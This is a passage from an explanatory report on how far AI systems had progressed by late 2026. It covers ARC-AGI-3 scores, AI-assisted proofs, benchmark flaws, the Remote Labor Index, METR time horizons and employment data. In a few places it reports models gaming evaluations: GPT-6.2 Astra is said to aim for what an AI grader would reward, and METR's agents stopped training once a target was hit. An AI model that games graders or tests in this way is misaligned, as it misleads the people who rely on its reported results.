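| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

### One model, two scores

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and keeps only the model's written notes between moves. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets long. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with its reasoning setting at "none", but only 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort.

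OpenAI and the foundation had already argued about this in August. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% under the official rules, which discarded its reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI reran the model with its own memory features. The company argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. The foundation replied that a common setup makes the comparison between companies fair. Since Astra's release, the foundation has published both scores.

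The adapter seems to make the comparison with people more equal, because human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier without having to rely on notes. But the standard harness does supply all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The gap between the scores then partly measures how well a model identifies what it will need to remember.

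The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, and OpenAI's best score on the standard harness also rose from 0.2% to 62.7% in six months. Researchers also build harnesses around particular games, and these may not help in others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another it scored 0% with or without it. For this reason the foundation keeps such results off its official leaderboard.

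Astra also learned the games efficiently, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels at maximum effort with the adapter. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a shorthand that it made up for each game. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation had paid people roughly $13 per attempt, plus small bonuses for success.

ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI, and said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike most real-world tasks, the games have fixed rules, clear goals and a small set of possible actions. A developer could also train a model on thousands of similar games. The private games are meant to make such training less useful, but the scores don't show how much of it a model has had.

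Scores on the previous ARC test also rose quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, a level that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats as noise. The winning score in the foundation's yearly contest then rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers) reached 36% on the contest's public leaderboard, though frontier models are thousands of times larger. A system that small can hardly be generally intelligent, so a respectable score on these puzzles doesn't require general intelligence. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

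### At the top of human ability

AI systems have also solved problems that the best human specialists could not. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. He did a substantial part of the work, guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a proof-checking language, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

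The human contribution to the Navier–Stokes result is disputed. These equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth start can lead to infinite speeds, called "blowup". In September OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that blowup can happen without any outside force.

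AGI Society points out that OpenAI credited the September proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra to formalise and check it. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but much weaker evidence about Astra, the product Brockman and Huang were praising.

Famous proofs show what AI can do at its best, but they aren't a test in the usual sense, because nobody fixed a list of problems in advance and counted the failures. FrontierMath has a fixed list of problems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with answers a computer can check, and OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6% of them. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath benchmark and had access to almost all of its questions, which is a reason to want scores on problems the company has never seen.

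In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

Errors of this kind are a growing problem as models approach the level of the people who write the questions. Astra scored 57.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that the official answer to 16 was incorrect or physically impossible, so a physicist who answered every question correctly would have scored only about 84%.

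Forecasting contests avoid leaked answers and faulty answer keys written in advance, because nobody knows the answers when the contest begins. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026 they led by 0.26 points, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) counts as a statistical tie. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems and which no AI had won before.

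In tests against experts, AI has roughly caught up at forecasting. The test questions must still have a clear outcome by a set date. Forecasters can be scored on whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June, but not on "What should this company worry about?", because that question has no agreed answer.

### Questions that are easy for people

The same models sometimes fail at tasks that most adults would find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, some in words and some with pictures. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

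The questions come in families of four close variants, which allows three kinds of result:

- On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly.
- When one success in four was enough, they solved every family.
- When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 86%.

Small error rates compound across answers, as they do across an agent's steps. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random mistakes, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. This hardly matters to someone who reads each answer, but it matters a great deal if the model handles thousands of invoices with nobody checking.

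Kelly and colleagues chose questions in a way that makes models look worse than they would on everyday questions. They collected embarrassing AI mistakes from social media, then wrote new questions on the same skills. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure seemed absurd. One could build a similar test for people out of optical illusions. People also make mistakes on easy questions, so the fair comparison for 86% is a person's score under the same strict rule, which may be below 100%.

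The pattern of mistakes is harder to explain away. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with questions in words. Two other studies from November 2026 found the same weakness. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models averaged 16% on counting objects in pictures, although they needed only one correct answer in three tries. For 62% of the counting questions, no model in the study found the correct answer.

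*TuringSpace* (2026) used spatial puzzles modelled on CAPTCHAs, the checks that websites use to tell people from bots. Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Across the frontier models, misreading the picture caused 57% of failures, most often because a model misjudged depth. The models clicked and dragged accurately, and only 7% of failures came from how they interacted with the screen. In all of these, a model missed something important by acting too early or by running several actions together. The models also often misread the results of their own moves, so this feedback did not correct their mistakes. ARC-AGI-3 largely avoids this weakness because its designers used simple coloured grids to test reasoning rather than visual perception.

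A model's score also depends on how the questions are worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) covers 21 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. When the problems were reworded, the median model failed at least one new version of 18% of the problems it had originally solved, and solved at least one new version of 64% of those it had originally failed. Testing a model once on one wording can therefore make it look better or worse than it is.

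### Is there one general ability behind the scores?

The same AI system can be superb at mathematics and poor at counting, which raises the question of whether AI has "general intelligence" at all. In psychology, the term refers to a common factor, *g*, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain his finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

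The method finds the single weighted total that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation, r, that total accounts for this share of the differences:

Share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Four unrelated tests would give 25%, the lowest possible share. With a correlation of 0.9 between each pair, the share is about 92%.

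Krakauer found that a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%. Much of the 90% may arise because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so it may be weaker evidence of a general factor than it appears. Similarly, among children aged four to fourteen, taller children tend to know more words because they are older, but tall six-year-olds don't necessarily know more words than short ones.

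Comparing models from the same period reduces the problem. On four of the benchmarks, the share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. Krakauer suggests that AI abilities were splitting into two kinds: searching deeply for a solution and recalling a broad range of facts. But the later group contains only four models, far too few to establish this. A larger study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found a share of 66% across 591 models.

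There probably is a general factor in how models perform on written tests, though it is weaker than the 90% suggests. A model that does better than its rivals on one such test usually does better on others, but the factor doesn't measure how any of them compare with people. None of the five benchmarks tested vision or long-term memory, so a model could score well on the general factor and still fail at a visual task such as counting the coffee mugs.

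### Older tests of general intelligence

People proposed tests for machine intelligence long before any machine might have passed them. AGI Society compares Astra with many of these proposals and notes that researchers have never agreed on one. In Alan Turing's Imitation Game, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain. For both tests, AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra.

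Other proposed tests require more than conversation. Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, which Astra cannot attempt without a robot body. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to take university courses and earn a degree. Good exam results are relevant but don't replace years of coursework. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do. AI has not met that standard, since even the best agents fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

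When Huang announced AGI, Gary Marcus responded with a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They had said that succeeding at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its humour and the characters' motives | Open |
| Do the same with a new novel | Open |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | Open |
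| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partly met: ARC-AGI-3, but its games are simple |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Open |
| Write prize-worthy books with little or no human help | Open |
| Write prize-worthy screenplays with little or no human help | Open |
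| Make Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human help | Partly met: mathematical proofs, but the human share varies or is disputed |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Largely met: Lean versions of the 2026 proofs |

AI may be able to do a task that is still "open". Models can write a sound legal brief or a faithful biography, but a few good examples don't show that they do so reliably. People have to judge the books and screenplays, and they may disagree. The evidence for AI is strongest on tasks where success is easy to recognise, such as proofs, which a computer can check, and games, which have clear winners. Developers can also use automatic checks to train their models, so AI may improve faster at these tasks than at work that only people can judge.

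## Performance on real jobs

Most paid work can't be checked against an answer key. A client looks at a logo or a floor plan, for example, and decides whether to accept it. To find out whether AI can do such work, researchers need people to judge the finished product as a client would.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations, floor plans, games and data analyses. They bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, as samples of past work. Each project includes the brief, any files needed, and the professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were about 29 hours and $630.

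An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and three evaluators compare their work. The agent succeeds if a majority judges that its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy a checklist and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost all the work failed, so high agreement could arise by chance. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

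In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the money, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper projects.

Success rates then rose quickly. The table combines the 2025 results with those in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

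| Agent or model | Results published | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the work, because agents tend to overrate their own output. The first agent kept revising until the critic approved the work or the money ran out.

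Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work, because the index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves talking to clients or colleagues, as well as jobs whose results take a long time to appear.

### What still fails

In 2025 many agents failed in basic ways. About 18% of their submissions contained corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house that changed its appearance from one picture to the next. The most common problem, in 46% of submissions, was poor quality. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

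By July 2026, the failures were often harder to see. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would have rejected Fable 5's work on both projects, and on an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Fable 5.2 may do better on these projects, but it still failed on 58.7% of the index.

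A client who looked only at GPT-5.5's picture might have accepted it. AI judges can make the same mistake. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could still help to track progress. To judge the work properly, it would have had to open and inspect the files in professional software, which the agents doing the work also struggle to do.

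Long projects weren't harder for the agents than short ones. Models sometimes took minutes to produce artwork or code that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A manager therefore can't safely use a job's length to predict whether an agent will succeed at it.

A success rate of 41% can be worth a lot or very little, depending on the price of an attempt. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer if it fails. If the attempt costs *a*, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the freelancer charges *h*, the client saves money on average when:

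a < p × h

At Fable 5.2's success rate, trying the agent first would save money on average only if an attempt cost less than about $83 for a $200 project, or about $260 for a $630 project. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. An attempt at that price would lose money on the median project and save it on many larger ones. This assumes the agent is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, and it leaves out the time the client spends checking the work for flaws.

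### Clear instructions and messy work

AI looks much better when someone has already divided the work into clear tasks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, also from autumn 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report for a police chief on buying new rifles. Experts compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance in nearly every sector, at a time when no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. Models did best when the instructions contained all the context, and less well in occupations where people build relationships over time or have to work out what a client really wants.

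Newer models still have this problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The two models in the title have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch evaluates AI professionally, so unfamiliarity with the models probably doesn't explain the result, but one small organisation's tasks may not resemble other people's.

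In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted. He also finds that it tends to aim for what an AI grader would reward. Altman said at its release that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a request for Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives about upcoming park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. This work went far beyond answering a question, but the business would still need subscribers.

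### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies are among the most eager users of their own models, and two have published data on how well the models perform researchers' everyday tasks. OpenAI released monthly figures in September 2026 and updated them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period.

In November, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared these data with benchmark results. At Google, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes, and at OpenAI on tasks that would take 16 minutes. Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

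Benchmarks suggest that AI can do much longer tasks. The usual measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, bases it on how long human experts take to do the same tasks. Naam calculated that benchmark-based estimates at the same 80% success rate were roughly six hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and roughly nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's.

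Part of the gap arises because METR's reference times are for generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the code may be as much as ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a gap of three or four times. Naam attributes the rest to benchmarks needing tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. Naam lacked measured time horizons for the newest models and estimated them from general capability scores, so errors in those estimates may explain some of the gap. Researchers also choose which tasks to give a model. If they assign harder ones as the models improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability. This could help explain why OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. A model that succeeds 80% of the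 time on 16-minute tasks may also still complete many tasks that take hours, but less reliably.

The data are strong evidence that a nine-hour time horizon does not mean an employee can hand over a day's work and expect to get it back finished. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, an omission Naam criticises, so it is unclear whether its models would show the same gap.

### How much work can an agent do before a person is cheaper?

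Employers care about cost as well as success. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only when the budget is below that level.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors had set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. From these it concluded that a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1% faster. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

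METR then ran six models, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. If A(x) is the percentage improvement an agent achieves with x dollars, its expenditure horizon is the budget at which:

A(x) = x / 2,500

Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, the amount at which the agent and a person would each have made training about 1.3% faster. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains came from random variation in training times and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

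Spending more helped the two better agents, but with diminishing returns. Each improved the speedrun by about as much as one or two typical human contributions. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of their ideas but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". Exceptions included a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its training logs. The models also tried tricks that were useful for little beyond the contest, such as stopping training as soon as the score reached the target.

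The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the middle figures are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that METR estimates had gone into the contest. But METR started the agents from a version that people, and in a few cases AI, had already improved many times, so the easy gains had already been made. Its setup was also wasteful. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have changed the horizons much. The Decoder points out that the study did not include newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, which might do better.

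By contrast, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks of the length at which the models succeed half the time. Both findings can be true, because an agent can be very cheap at work within its ability, while extra spending may buy little once it has no more useful approaches to try.

### People working with AI

METR's speedrun agents worked alone, but most people at work use AI as an assistant. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR published a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

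That trial is now mainly of historical interest because it used early-2025 tools, chiefly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In early 2026, Becker and colleagues reported a follow-up in which programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took about 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. The researchers thought the true benefit was probably larger. Some programmers, unwilling to work without AI, had refused to take part or had held back tasks, so the tasks where AI helped most were often missing.

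This problem makes it hard to repeat the experiment with current tools, and companies mostly rely on weaker evidence. METR cites staff surveys with estimated productivity gains of about two to four times, and an Anthropic report that its staff merged eight times as many lines of code with the help of a model called Mythos. The 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust the surveys, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI had helped. Lines of code are easier to count, but an increase in code doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in progress.

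AI can also save one person time while creating extra work for someone else. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, describes a survey in which 40% of 1,150 American workers said they had received low-quality AI-generated work in the past month. Somebody then had to redo that work. Dan Hendrycks, who helped create the Remote Labor Index, told Jones that people and AI together would at first do better than either alone, but that AI alone would eventually be more efficient, as happened in chess.

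### Employment

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the effect should appear in employment figures. Studies from 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether it does, even for young workers, who often do the simpler tasks that AI handles best.

The Stanford paper *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do or help with many of its tasks. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that something else, such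 as a weak economy, was at least partly responsible.

The three studies disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different countries and measure different things. For example, a firm can stop hiring juniors for years before its total headcount visibly shrinks. None of the studies found mass unemployment caused by AI. All three came out before Fable 5.2, so they reflect what employers did with models that failed at least three-quarters of the Remote Labor Index.

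### Do organisations set the pace?

One explanation for the modest effects on employment is that organisations change more slowly than AI does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took time to spread. They distinguished new AI methods from the products built on them and from people's adoption of those products. They expected the large economic effects to come "on the timescale of decades".

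In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the central argument but expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard such bottlenecks as permanent. They want researchers to ask whether drug testing itself could become faster, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

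They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

The Remote Labor Index counts against this second claim. Its projects have no automatic answer key and people judge the results, yet the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The chasm may still be real for research, where nobody supplies a brief and finding a worthwhile question is part of the job, but AI has been catching up fast on commissioned work with clear instructions.

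The same rise does not refute the argument about organisations, because the index measures what AI can do, not whether anyone uses it. Before the AI started, somebody had already written each brief, collected the files and settled what the client wanted. In most companies, that preparation is a large part of the work. A company also has to decide who checks the result, who is responsible for mistakes and which confidential files the agent may see. A better model can help with some of these decisions, but it doesn't speed up approval from a cautious legal department.

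Such obstacles should matter least in freelance work. A client who switches from a freelancer to an AI agent doesn't have to dismiss anyone or reorganise a department, and can switch back for the next project. If capability determines how quickly AI is adopted, prices and demand for freelance design, animation and audio work should fall soon after agents become good enough to do it. If prices and demand hold up for years while scores on the index approach 100%, Kapoor and colleagues will have much stronger evidence for their view than they have now.

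Change could come faster if new companies built around AI take customers from old ones that haven't adapted. This is plausible in software or advertising, where starting a business is cheap and there are few rules. It is much less plausible for hospitals, where a new competitor would need the same licences and have to run the same clinical trials.

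## Measurements of the pace of improvement

Most benchmarks can track AI progress for only a year or two. At first every model scores near zero, and before long the best ones score near 100%. Researchers then have to write a harder test, and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by rating tasks by how long they take people. This scale has no upper limit, although researchers still have to write the long tasks.

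### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it, is the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gets the number in five steps:

1. It assembles tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. By March 2026 METR (2026) had about 230 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
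2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. Each model tries each task about six to eight times.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. On this scale, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two.
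5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

One can write the curve as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | A few seconds | – |
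| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 50 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos (early version) | Tested in March 2026, before release | At least 16 h | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

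The later figures are rough. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 that runs from under two hours to more than 20. For the early Mythos, the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The figure for Astra comes from a larger set of tasks that METR introduced in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes this set, drawing on reporting by The Information.

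A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long those tasks take people. People often misread it as how long the model can work alone, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The reference times come from people new to each task, who are slower than experienced employees.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Suppose a model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its chance of success would then fall by half with each extra *h* minutes, and the ratio of the two horizons would be fixed:

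80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

For Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR measured about 70 minutes. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 93 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a measured horizon of 27 minutes.

The likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for a model. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between tries only on the rest. A manager who sees the model fail therefore can't count on a second attempt to succeed, and would do better to learn which kinds of task the model can handle.

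The same pattern gives models a better chance on very long tasks than a constant failure rate would. For a 40-hour task, a constant rate would give Opus 4.6 about a 10% chance of success, while the curve through its two measured horizons gives about 33%. That curve also puts its 99% horizon at around 20 seconds, which illustrates how far a 12-hour horizon is from dependable work. The 20-second figure is only a calculation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

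### From hours to a working year

The original paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Later data confirmed the faster pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the updated figures, gave a doubling time of around three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025, or about tenfold growth a year.

Projections depend heavily on the doubling time. A person works about 2,000 hours a year. For the time horizon to reach that length from 16 hours, it has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. That would take about two years if the horizon doubles every 105 days, or four years if it doubles every seven months.

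The same post also plotted a line in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026, but that doesn't seem to have happened. Faisal reports that METR's November data show a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would go from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a working year in about 20 months.

But a doubling may not be the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through the two-to-30-minute range roughly between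 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from this unevenness in the scale. The unevenness can't explain the fast doubling since then, because Fithian found the scale close to even above 30 minutes.

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in 2025 that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, and that a trend in software tasks is weak evidence about other work. METR's results partly support them. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. On tasks that require reading a computer screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. METR (2026) also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about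 two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The journalist Timothy Lee has pointed out that models work less well as the amount of text they have to keep in view grows, which would do the most harm on long projects. A year of work also differs in kind from an afternoon's work: the goal changes, colleagues have to agree, and nobody can specify at the start everything that will matter later. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar point in 2025, when many readers took the trend to mean AGI within five years. It argued that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

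Long tasks are also hard to test. According to a reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, researchers spent several years of combined work measuring how long people take on the existing tasks, and the set of times is incomplete. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained, so longer tasks that a computer can mark are less typical of real work.

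METR tried to deal with both problems in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on longer and more open-ended tasks. For much of the new range, METR relied on estimates of how long people would take. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that depended on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model can therefore have a horizon of a week on programming and still be poor at work that a person might do in an afternoon. Naam also argues this, based on the much shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google.

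### An index made from many benchmarks

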